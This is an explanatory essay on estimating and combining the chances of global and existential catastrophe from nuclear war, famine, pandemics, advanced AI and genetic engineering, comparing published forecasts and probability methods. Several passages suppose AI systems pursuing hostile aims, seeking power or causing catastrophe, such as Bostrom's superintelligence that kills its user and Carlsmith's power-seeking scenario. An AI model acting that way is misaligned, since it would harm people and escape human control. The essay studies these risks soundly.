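# Assessing the combined danger of war, famine, pandemics, advanced AI and genetic engineering

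## What the gauntlet claim says

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that the number of risks, and the need to face them all together, "creates an intimidating gauntlet that humanity must run". Running the gauntlet was once a military punishment in which the offender ran between two rows of men who each struck at him, and getting past one man did not stop the next from striking. Applied to humanity, the word means a set of dangers that people face in the same period, all of which they must survive. War, famine, pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and genetic engineering are one such set. Assessing them jointly means estimating how likely humanity is to survive all five and working out what would improve its chances.

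Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and his essay lists five categories of danger from AI: AI systems that pursue hostile aims of their own, people who use AI to kill on a large scale, people who use it to seize power, mass unemployment together with extreme concentration of wealth, and the side effects of very fast change. War and engineered disease appear mainly as things that AI could make worse. Famine and natural pandemics have no category. So anyone who applies the gauntlet claim to the wider set of dangers is extending a statement about one technology. Amodei sees systems in development that outsiders do not, but because his company sells AI, he also has a commercial interest in some of his conclusions, such as the one that nobody can stop the technology or even slow it much. He gives no probability for the gauntlet. He writes that he does not mean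 to convey "certainty or even likelihood", and that the odds are good if people act decisively.

### Where the idea comes from

The title of Amodei's essay goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. In the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, an astronomer who hopes to meet an alien civilization says she would ask how it survived its technological adolescence. Sagan's essay *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, written when the world had about four billion people, had already used the phrase for humanity's current period. He listed the reasons some observers expected collapse: hostility between nations, nuclear arsenals, growing populations, the gap between rich and poor, shortages of food and resources, and damage to the environment. Sagan thought that a single radio message from another civilization would prove that a species can live through such a period. It would, but it would not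 show how many other civilizations had perished.

In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) trace scientists' concern about existential risk to physicists who worked on the atomic bomb, then describe how environmental worries grew after the Second World War. They credit Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) as the first non-fiction book to classify the whole range of these risks.

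Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) shifted the focus to newer technologies. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, worried about genetics, nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He considered them a different kind of threat for two reasons. First, an engineered organism or a self-copying machine can multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Second, knowledge alone might be enough to make the newer weapons, without the rare materials a nuclear bomb needs, which would put them within reach of small groups or individuals. Amodei read the essay when it came out and shares the worry about individuals, but he rejects Joy's proposal to give up whole areas of technology. Joy also quoted a 1994 passage in which Sagan imagined civilizations that either pass through a "time of perils"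 or perish, and later writers kept using the phrase.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied definitions and ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by how probable he thought each was, offering the order as a starting point for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in third, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, a genetically engineered organism fifth, and natural disease ninth. Amodei's essay has no separate category for nanotechnology. Both men leave room for dangers nobody has thought of yet, which is sensible because lists like these date quickly.

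In 2003 Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, argued that long before anyone could build a doomsday weapon, technology would let millions of people cause events as bad as the worst terrorist attacks. Society might then gradually decay because people would know that nobody could prevent a repetition. The word "gauntlet" is apt because, as Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020), an existential catastrophe allows no second chance, so humanity must avoid every one across its whole future. The book also estimates the probability of each danger.

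### The five dangers

The war that matters most is one between great powers, especially a nuclear one. Bostrom thought it uncertain whether an all-out nuclear war would exterminate humanity. He pointed out that nobody understood its climatic effects well, and that civilization might collapse even if some people survived the first effects. Such a war could start without any government deciding to start it. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo against American warships, and the political officer agreed. Ord writes that on any of the three other submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

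Famine matters for humanity as a whole when food runs short in many regions at once, so that none has enough to spare for the rest. Bostrom does not list it among his causes of sudden extinction, perhaps because it so often results from something else. An assessor still has to count each death from hunger once, either under famine or under whatever caused it.

A pandemic is an outbreak of infectious disease that spreads across the world. Bostrom noted that travel, trade in food and city life help a new disease reach a large share of humanity quickly. This heading covers natural outbreaks and natural pathogens that escape from laboratories, while pathogens that people have altered belong under genetic engineering. That boundary is a convention, but without it an assessor will probably count engineered plagues twice.

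Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. People could use such systems to do harm, and the systems could also do harm that nobody asked for. Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligent machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Amodei doubts that real systems are so single-minded. His looser argument is that training produces many strange, unintended behaviours, some of which will be both persistent and destructive, and that these could be enough to cause disaster in a sufficiently capable system. He considers the risk real but rejects the view that theory alone shows disaster to be inevitable or even probable.

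Genetic engineering covers two dangers, altered organisms that spread on their own and changes to human genes that children inherit. Joy mainly feared an engineered plague, created for war, for terrorism or by accident. Bostrom cited a roughly similar accident, in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. Amodei adds mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that existing life might be unable to break down because their molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. The scientists who warned about them in 2024 thought someone could plausibly create them within one to a few decades.

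Joy also feared that people might use heritable changes to re-engineer themselves into several unequal species and so undermine the idea of equality on which democracy rests. This danger has little in common with that of an altered virus, which could kill huge numbers of people within months. Heritable changes spread over generations and may kill nobody. Any harm would be to how people live together, and it would count as a catastrophe for humanity only if it were very widespread or permanent. A single probability for "genetic engineering" would therefore be of little use.

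### Three claims in one word

The gauntlet claim is that the dangers coincide, that after surviving one humanity must still face the next, and that they interact, so nobody can deal with them one by one. A person can accept any of these three claims and doubt the others, and each needs its own evidence.

Whether the dangers coincide depends on when each one arrives. Nuclear arsenals and natural disease already exist, so the open question is whether AI and genetic engineering will become dangerous enough while the arsenals still exist. Answering it would take a dated forecast for each technology and some account of how accurate such forecasts have been. Their record is mixed. In 2000, Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything from molecules up, was quite likely within twenty years, but it has not come. His suggestion that an intelligent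 robot might be possible by 2030 looks far more plausible today than it did then. President Kennedy predicted that perhaps 25 states would have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s, but Beard and Bronson count only ten that have ever developed them. They partly credit people who worked to reduce the danger, and if they are right, a failed forecast does not show that the danger was imaginary.

Surviving one danger does not exempt humanity from later ones. This is almost a truism when the dangers have separate causes, since a vaccine can't stop a missile. The claim becomes substantial when surviving one danger can change the odds for others. Assessing it then means looking at what happened after earlier escapes and considering whether each danger ends or persists. Within a year of the Cuban crisis, a treaty banned most nuclear tests, but both sides kept their arsenals. The Doomsday Clock,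 which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets to show how serious it judges the danger to be, stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953 and at seventeen in 1991, after the Cold War. So a danger can recede a long way without disappearing. AI might be an exception, because a superhuman system that did what people wanted could help them against disease and perhaps against war, so surviving the danger from AI would reduce several others. Sagan, and later the philosopher Derek Parfit, hoped that the whole dangerous period would end.

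Assessing how the dangers interact requires the most evidence. For each pair, an assessor needs to estimate how likely one danger is if the other has happened and if it hasn't, and to identify a mechanism that explains the difference. The mechanism can be a shared cause. For example, hostility between great powers could make war more likely and also push governments to hurry their work on AI, so the two dangers would tend to rise together even if neither caused the other. Rees's decaying society is another mechanism, since such a society would presumably cope worse with the next shock, but he did not quantify the effect. There is no series of global catastrophes from which to measure such effects, so the estimates have to come from smaller disasters, models and judgement.

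Amodei thinks the dangers interact partly because measures against one can make another worse. If he is right, a health ministry, a defence ministry and an AI regulator could each do its own job well and still leave the total danger higher than before. If the interaction turns out to be weak, the gauntlet is just a list of separate dangers, and separate institutions can keep handling them.

### Two kinds of catastrophe

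None of these claims makes clear what humanity is supposed to survive. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity or does comparable damage worldwide. Writers often put the threshold at 10%, which today would be about 800 million people. An existential catastrophe, in Bostrom's definition, would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord's definition covers extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia, but not a new dark age, however terrible, from which people could eventually recover. Bostrom excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and a world war with conventional weapons for the same reason.

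A well-known figure from Rees shows what happens when people mix the two up. Crispin Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a sceptical review of Rees's book *Our Final Century*, quotes him as giving no better than even odds that "our present civilisation on earth" will last until 2100. The subtitle of the same book called this a 50-50 threat to humanity's survival, and the abstract of the American edition, *Our final hour* (2003), likewise gives humanity itself a 50-50 chance. But a civilization can fall, with enormous loss of life, and the survivors can build another. To get from Rees's figure to an existential one, an assessor has to multiply:

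chance of permanent collapse = chance of collapse × chance that nobody recovers, given a collapse

If one collapse in ten were permanent, Rees's 50% chance of collapse would mean a 5% chance of permanent collapse. If one in a hundred were permanent, the chance would be 0.5%. Both fractions are invented, and neither result includes the chance of a permanent loss without a collapse, such as a world tyranny that never ends. Someone who read the subtitle literally would overstate the existential risk from collapse tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

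People can also make the opposite mistake of using an extinction estimate as the figure for global catastrophe, which leaves out every disaster that kills a billion people without causing extinction. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30%, and said that it did not include the many horrors short of extinction.

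## Choosing the outcome and estimating each danger

Before looking for numbers, an assessor has to decide which outcome to count, over what period, and how to categorize the dangers. Otherwise, they can easily adopt the choices in the first source they find and then add figures based on different ones.

### Outcome, period and headings

The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) also cites a much lower threshold for a global catastrophe than 10%, set at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. Covid-19 passes this lower threshold (Ord has put its possible death toll above 25 million) but falls far short of 10%.

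The choice of outcome can also change which danger ranks first. Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, used forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The forecasts gave AI, nuclear war and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms) each a 9.6% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity this century. The chance of killing more than 95% was 7.2% for AI, 0.86% for synthetic biology and 0.38% for nuclear war. The forecasters therefore expected three in four of these AI catastrophes to kill more than 95% of humanity, compared with one in twenty-five of the nuclear ones. Someone worried about extinction would rank AI far ahead of the other two, even though all three are equally likely to kill around a billion people or more.

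A joint assessment should use global catastrophe as its main outcome and give existential catastrophe a separate column. Famine and natural disease are very unlikely to cause extinction, and smaller disasters are better evidence about the chance of losing a tenth of humanity than about the chance of losing everyone. The death threshold also needs a time limit. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise held in 2022, an event counted only if at least 10% of people died within five years, so a famine that killed the same number over fifteen years would not qualify.

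Periods are easier to convert than outcomes. If the annual chance stays constant:

chance over n years = 1 − (1 − annual chance)ⁿ

Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates lists Ord's total as 17% over a century, or 0.19% a year. At that rate, the chance over the eighty years to 2100 is about 14%. This conversion assumes a constant rate, so it works for volcanic eruptions, whose rate hardly changes, but not for AI. The tournament's superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) put the chance that AI causes extinction at 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. Spreading the 0.38% evenly would give about 0.14% by 2050, more than four times their forecast.

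An assessor needs a rule for classifying disasters that cause other disasters. If a nuclear war darkens the sky and ruins harvests, and most of the victims starve, the assessor can count the deaths under war, the first cause, or under famine, the manner of death. In an invented example, catastrophic nuclear war has a 4% chance, three quarters of which comes from wars that reach the threshold only through hunger, and catastrophic famine without a war has a further 1% chance. Counting by first cause gives 4% for war and 1% for famine, while counting by manner of death gives 1% for war and 4% for famine. An assessor who mixes the two rules could put down 4% for each, counting the same three percentage points twice. Counting by first cause is usually better because it keeps attention on the decision or accident that someone could have prevented.

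AI makes the categories overlap further. Hadshar reports, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, that participants named bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. Williams, in a companion summary on biology, says some experts may have been thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen when they answered the general question about pathogens. The same scenario may therefore be counted in two of the published figures, and nobody can now remove the double counting.

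Famine has the opposite problem, since hardly anyone estimates it separately. Most of the risk belongs under the other dangers that could cause a famine, but an assessor still has to estimate famines that begin with a volcano or a failed harvest. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, puts the annual chance of a supereruption at 0.0067%, or about 0.5% by 2100. If one supereruption in ten starved a tenth of humanity within five years, the chance of such a famine by 2100 would be about 0.05%. The one in ten is a guess. The superforecasters gave only 0.05% to all non-human causes of catastrophe together, so they cannot have assumed a much higher fraction unless they thought supereruptions were rarer than RAND did. Simultaneous harvest failures from weather or crop disease would need a separate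 estimate.

### Methods and what each one suits

Counting past events works best for hazards that have changed little over a long time. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a calculation that uses the survival of the genus *Homo* to put the annual risk of extinction from causes unrelated to human activity below 1 in 870,000. But early humans did not depend on power grids and food imports, so a shock they survived might do more damage now.

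Epidemics are harder to estimate because the record is patchy and medicine has changed. Williams reports that the tournament's teams looked for past outbreaks that killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. They usually arrived at an annual chance between 0.1% and 0.5%, depending on how far back they went and which outbreaks they included. The most common figures were 0.3% to 0.35%, which imply a chance of about 20% to 24% by 2100, while the full range of 0.1% to 0.5% implies 7.5% to 32%. Most forecasters went below the historical rate, citing vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no immunity, as when smallpox reached the Americas. A disease would now have to be new to everyone to do that. Other participants pointed to faster travel and ageing populations as reasons for going higher.

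Estimates of the danger from war depend heavily on which years of the record they include. In a later exercise, Grilo took the share of humanity that died in conflict in each year from 1400 to 2000 and fitted a power law, a curve that describes how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Using only the 33 deadliest years, he got an annual chance of about 1 in 6 billion for a war that kills everyone. Including milder years raised the estimate, because the fitted curve then fell more slowly. The usual objection to figures this small is that nobody can be so sure of a model. Giving even a 1% chance to a rival model in which the annual risk is 1 in 100,000 raises the combined estimate to about 1 in 10 million, about 600 times higher. Grilo replies that a rival model deserves less weight the further its predictions depart from the record of past wars. But that record is a poor test of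 predictions about nuclear war, because only two nuclear weapons fell on cities in those six centuries.

Physical models follow a cause through known mechanisms, so they are well suited to estimating how bad a disaster would be. They can also estimate how likely it is when the cause is itself a predictable physical process. Astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and on that basis Ord put the chance of such an impact in the next century at 1 in 120,000. Physical models can't predict whether a government will launch its missiles, and modelling teams still disagree about how much the smoke from a nuclear war would cool the planet. Epidemiological models have a similar limit. They can calculate a death toll from how many people each case infects and what share of those infected die, but modellers have to guess both numbers for a pathogen that nobody has made.

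In scenario analysis, an assessor breaks a story into steps, estimates each one given the steps before it, and multiplies. Hadshar quotes an example from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith about AI systems capable of strategic planning, with 2070 as the end date. He gave 65% to their becoming possible and affordable, 80% to strong incentives to build and use them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than versions that seek power but look attractive, and 65% to some of the power-seeking versions doing damage on the scale of a trillion dollars or more:

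0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%

Breaking the estimate into steps lets a critic say which step is wrong, but small errors compound. Adding ten percentage points to every step raises the final estimate from 14% to 25%, and few people could defend their estimate of any step to within ten points.

Where none of these methods works, researchers ask people for estimates. Expert elicitation is the only method that covers all the dangers on one scale, so most published tables rely on it, but it can only collect what people already believe. The answers also depend on the wording. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the framing, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad. Pooled answers can also be inconsistent. Grilo noticed that Metaculus forecasters gave a 4.2% chance to losing 95% of humanity from any cause and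 a 7.2% chance to losing it from AI alone. The first figure can't be lower than the second, because it includes AI.

### The main published estimates

People quote Ord's table most readily, perhaps because it is short and complete. The figures are his own judgements, and he claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. In 2024 he reviewed four of the dangers and concluded that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes in pandemic and AI risk were mixed. On nuclear war, he cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and a collapse in funding for arms control work. On pandemics, he weighed the speed of the Covid vaccines, which were ready within a year when the previous record was ten years, against weak spending on preparation for the next outbreak. On AI, he welcomed the new attention from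 governments but worried about racing between the largest technology companies.

Ord did not revise any of the numbers, because he had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten and thought none had changed by that much. This is honest, but it means the nuclear risk could double and his entry for it would still be 1 in 1,000. His figures can help someone decide which danger deserves the most attention this century, but they are too coarse to show whether last year was more dangerous than the year before.

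The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more elaborate attempt. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts alone, then joined teams, where they debated, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts. The organisers paid for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. They could not check forecasts for 2100 in time to pay for them, so for questions beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for accurately predicting one another's forecasts. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, presented this as a remedy for slow feedback. People who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to do better on short-range questions, according to Hadshar, but no one knows whether the link holds over eighty years. The best reciprocal scorers gave lower estimates of risk. However, the superforecasters scored well mainly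 by predicting one another, which may only mean that they know one another.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where specialists gave a 12% chance of catastrophe and superforecasters about 2%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of argument. Some participants blamed the format, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time discussion of the question had died down.

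The estimates also depend on who took part. The organisers recruited some experts through groups that work on existential risk, and 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people already worry about these dangers. Only 14 participants counted as experts on biological risk, and only seven of them remained by the final survey. Participants answered the questions about pathogen catastrophes in surveys, without discussion, because the organisers feared that written arguments might help someone build a weapon. The expert figure for extinction by disease is therefore the median of seven undebated answers. People who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook more than separate investigations of the five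 dangers.

In a 2022 law, Congress required an assessment of catastrophic risk over the next thirty years. Willis and colleagues at RAND covered AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They described the worst consequences of each hazard, said what they could about its likelihood and graded the evidence, but decided not to focus on probabilities. They found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence about laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens, and little of any kind for AI. They judged that overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the coming decade. The assessment is a good description of what people know, but it gives officials no common scale for comparing the six hazards.

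The table lists these estimates alongside the medians from a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophic risk. A dash means the sources used here give no figure.

| Danger | Superforecasters, 2022: at least 10% die within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022: fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | Experts in the field, 2022: fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Conference survey, 2008: extinction by 2100 | Willis and colleagues, 2024: likelihood |
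|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% | 1% | Published estimates that one occurs this century run from negligible to over 80% |
| Natural pandemic | 1% | 0.0018% | – | 0.01% | 0.05% | Rising, no figure |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.01%, natural and engineered together | about 3% | 2% | Little evidence, no figure |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% | 5% | "Deeply uncertain", no figure |
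| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 6% | 17% | 19% | No figure |

Comparing estimates within a column is fairly safe, because they share one outcome and one period. People go wrong when they compare across a row, where outcomes and periods can differ. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. His broader outcome and longer period can't explain the whole gap, because a plague that ruined humanity's future would almost certainly kill at least a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters gave only 0.8% to that lesser outcome. They disagree with him about the danger itself, and so do others. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes published criticism of Ord's pandemic figure as too high, and Aird lists a 2017 estimate for biowarfare and bioterrorism that comes to about 0.02% over a century.

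Even careful researchers group estimates of different outcomes together. In her comparison of AI forecasts, Hadshar places Carlsmith's 14% in the row for events that kill more than 10% of humanity, although he was estimating the chance of damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. For comparison, Willis and colleagues think a nuclear war could destroy hundreds of trillions of dollars. Hadshar's footnotes give the correct definition, but people often quote numbers without the footnotes. Copying can also introduce errors. Hadshar lists James Fodor's estimate of existential risk from AI as 0.0005%, while Aird lists it as 0.05%. Someone probably read a probability of 0.0005 as a percentage, which made the estimate a hundred times lower.

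A guess also looks much firmer once arithmetic has given it decimal places. Few estimators are as frank as the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Aird quotes as saying of his own estimate, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." Grilo reports a 0.299% chance of extinction from nuclear war, which he built from the Metaculus forecasts, another researcher's guesses about recovery and several of his own. Nearly a fifth of it comes from wars that kill less than 10% of humanity, because he assumed that the chance of extinction rises in a straight line from zero with no deaths to 3% with 90% deaths, which gives every war in between some chance of causing extinction. "Somewhere around 0.1% to 1%" would have conveyed as much. The wording of a question can matter even more than the method. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their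 estimates of extinction fell about a millionfold, as a reader of its announcement pointed out. An employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, though he expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants.

Recently published papers don't necessarily contain recent estimates. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review relies on Ord's 2020 figures and the 2008 survey, and the 2025 paper by Karger and colleagues presents forecasts that closed on 31 October 2022. Neither replaces an older estimate. All the percentages for pathogens in the table predate the December 2024 warning about mirror bacteria, and all those for AI predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. An assessor needs to record the date the estimator last considered the question.

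### How the tournament's forecasts have turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. The clearest case was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. AI systems also did better on three standard tests of language models than most participants expected. Across these four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

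By contrast, the participants overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So the participants were not too cautious about technology in general. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

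The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts that nothing will happen scores very well on those questions, and would keep doing so until a catastrophe occurred. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There were weak signs that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation.

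The results don't show that the experts were right about the danger from AI, or that their 3% for extinction should replace the superforecasters' 0.38%. Accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. A survey after the tournament helps show how much of the disagreement came from expecting slow progress in AI. Participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can do any human job) exists by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. Even on that assumption, the superforecasters' median was below the experts' original 2%. Most of the gap must therefore come from what each group thinks would happen once such systems exist, and the result of a mathematics competition is little evidence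 of that. However, "by 2070" includes 2069, so a superforecaster who now expected the technology much sooner might go above 1%, because there would be more years left in which something could go wrong.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. Later answers will help us judge the forecasts about AI, but they will help little with forecasts of the rarest events. If the superforecasters are right about nuclear war, there is a 96% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophic one. If the true risk is a tenth of their estimate, the chance is 99.6%. Because we can observe the century only once, reaching 2100 without such a war would barely help us tell which estimate was right.

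### A starting set of numbers

The superforecasters' figures for global catastrophe are the best starting point for a joint assessment because they share one outcome and one end date, and cover every danger on the list except famine and heritable changes to human genes. Superforecasters haven't, however, earned special trust for forecasts eighty years ahead. The Metaculus forecasts that Grilo collected are for a similar outcome and can serve as higher alternatives for war and engineered disease, while the tournament specialists' forecast can do the same for AI. Rounded to reflect the limits of the evidence, the estimates are 4% to 10% for nuclear war, 1% to 10% for engineered pathogens, 2% to 12% for AI, about 1% for natural pandemics, and about 0.05% for famine that begins with an eruption. War without nuclear weapons has no estimate here, and heritable genetic change is better described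 in words, since its harm would not be measured in deaths.

These ranges span the estimates from serious attempts at the same question, but a reasonable estimate could fall outside them. The AI entry most needs replacing, because the forecasts are four years old and both groups have already underestimated how fast the technology would progress.

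## Combining the separate estimates into one figure

The easiest way to find the chance that at least one danger strikes is to work out the chance that none does and subtract it from 100%. Two dangers are independent if learning that one has struck would not change the chance of the other. The chance of escaping both is then the product of the chances of escaping each. If one danger has a 10% chance and another has 20%, humanity escapes both with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, so the chance of at least one is 28%. For independent dangers with probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pn:

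chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)

Real dangers are seldom independent, but two limits apply to the total probability that at least one strikes in a century, however the dangers depend on one another. The total can't be lower than the largest single probability, because whenever that danger strikes, at least one has struck. It equals the largest probability if the less likely dangers only strike in the same centuries as the most likely one. The total also can't be higher than the sum of the probabilities, because the sum counts a century with two disasters twice. It equals the sum if no two dangers ever strike in the same century.

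### Checking published totals

The earlier table gave Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI, nuclear war and the two kinds of pandemic (the "about 3%" for engineered pandemics is 1 in 30). Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) covers his less familiar estimates, which are 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes lasting tyranny and nanotechnology, and 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and other environmental damage. The risks from the remaining natural hazards are too small to matter here.

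If all these dangers are independent, the formula gives 17.8%. The total must lie between 10%, the AI entry alone, and 19.0%, the sum of all the entries. Ord's own total is one in six, or 16.7%, slightly below the independent figure. He expects most pairs of risks to be positively correlated, meaning that they tend to occur in the same possible futures, and this would lower the total. But the gap is only about one percentage point, and rounding could explain it just as well, so his total doesn't show how strongly the risks are correlated.

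Adding the percentages would have overstated the total for independent dangers by only about one point here. The error grows quickly as the percentages get larger. Five independent dangers of 20% each add up to 100%, which would make disaster certain, but the formula gives 67%.

A total also depends on which dangers it includes. With only AI, nuclear war and the two kinds of pandemic, Ord's figures give 13.1%. The other 4.7 points come mostly from the unforeseen and mixed groups, which have the least evidence behind them. A total for five named dangers is therefore not directly comparable with Ord's one in six, which covers a different list.

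The limits offer a quick test of whether someone's estimates are consistent. The Metaculus forecasts for losing 95% of humanity, described earlier, failed it. The superforecasters' extinction figures are odd in the opposite direction. Their medians for AI, nuclear war and the two kinds of pandemic add up to 0.47%, but their median for extinction from all causes was 1%. Perhaps they saw more danger outside the list than on it, or the gap could come from using medians. If three forecasters each give 3% to a different danger and nothing to the other two, the median total is 3%, but the median for each danger is zero. A group's median total therefore won't necessarily match a total calculated from its separate medians.

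### What a common cause does

Suppose humanity faces five independent dangers, each with a 5% chance of striking this century. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%, and the chance of two or more is 2.3%.

Now suppose that all five dangers depend on a common cause, such as hostility between the great powers, that has a 50% chance of being present. Each danger has a 10% chance if the cause is present and no chance if it is absent, and the dangers are otherwise independent. Each one still has a 5% chance overall, so a table of separate estimates would look the same as before. But the chance of at least one is now half of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 20.5%, and the chance of two or more is 4.1%.

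In both versions, a thousand such centuries contain 250 disasters on average, because five dangers at 5% each make a quarter of a disaster per century. When the dangers are independent, the disasters fall in 226 different centuries, 23 of which have more than one. With the common cause, they fall in 205 centuries, 41 of which have more than one. The common cause therefore increases both the number of centuries with no disaster and the number with more than one.

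Whether this is good or bad for humanity depends on how many blows it can take. If any one of the five would be fatal, correlation helps, because a second fatal disaster in the same century can do no further harm, and the chance of ruin falls from 22.6% to 20.5%. If humanity could survive any one of them but not two, the chance of ruin rises from 2.3% to 4.1%. Brennan (2019), in *Combination existential risks*, takes the second possibility seriously because extinctions of animal species often have several causes. One of the cases is a nuclear war that shrinks the population and a pandemic that shrinks it further. (How much an earlier disaster weakens a society's defences is a separate question from how often two disasters coincide.)

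The usefulness of a combined figure depends on the type of catastrophe. *Total existential risk*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that people can compare existential risks by what each adds to the total because the outcomes are assumed to be about equally bad. Global catastrophes vary far more in severity. A plague that kills 10% of humanity and a war that kills 60% count the same in the total, and a century with both counts no more than a century with only one. Assessors of global catastrophes should therefore report the chance of two or more alongside the chance of at least one.

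The example holds each danger at 5% and changes only how the dangers cluster, so it doesn't show that hostility between great powers makes humanity safer. If an assessor arrived at 5% without thinking about hostility, and then realises that hostility makes every danger more likely, the assessor has to raise the separate estimates, and the total will probably rise with them. The example also averages over two situations. The chance of at least one disaster is 41% when the common cause is present and zero when it is absent. Someone who already knows that the great powers are hostile should use the 41%.

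Rau (2026) explains in a Gresham College lecture that when gas prices quadrupled in autumn 2021, many smaller British energy suppliers got into trouble at once because they had fixed the price of only part of their gas in advance. None could make up losses in one region with profits in another. Their thin reserves would have been reasonable if the risks had been independent. Researchers also assume independence, because it simplifies the mathematics. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) reworks a well-known 1980 result on the conflict between avoiding large disasters and sharing risk fairly, because that assumption limited the result's relevance to real catastrophes.

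Nobody has a record from which to measure the correlations between humanity's dangers. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, an unsigned set of notes on the chapter in which Ord combines the risks, raises the question of whether anyone can estimate these correlations reliably. Ord gets around this by doing the calculation three times, assuming that the dangers are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated (so that no two ever strike together), and checking whether the conclusion changes. With his own figures, the three totals are 17.8%, 10% and 19.0%, a tolerable spread for most purposes.

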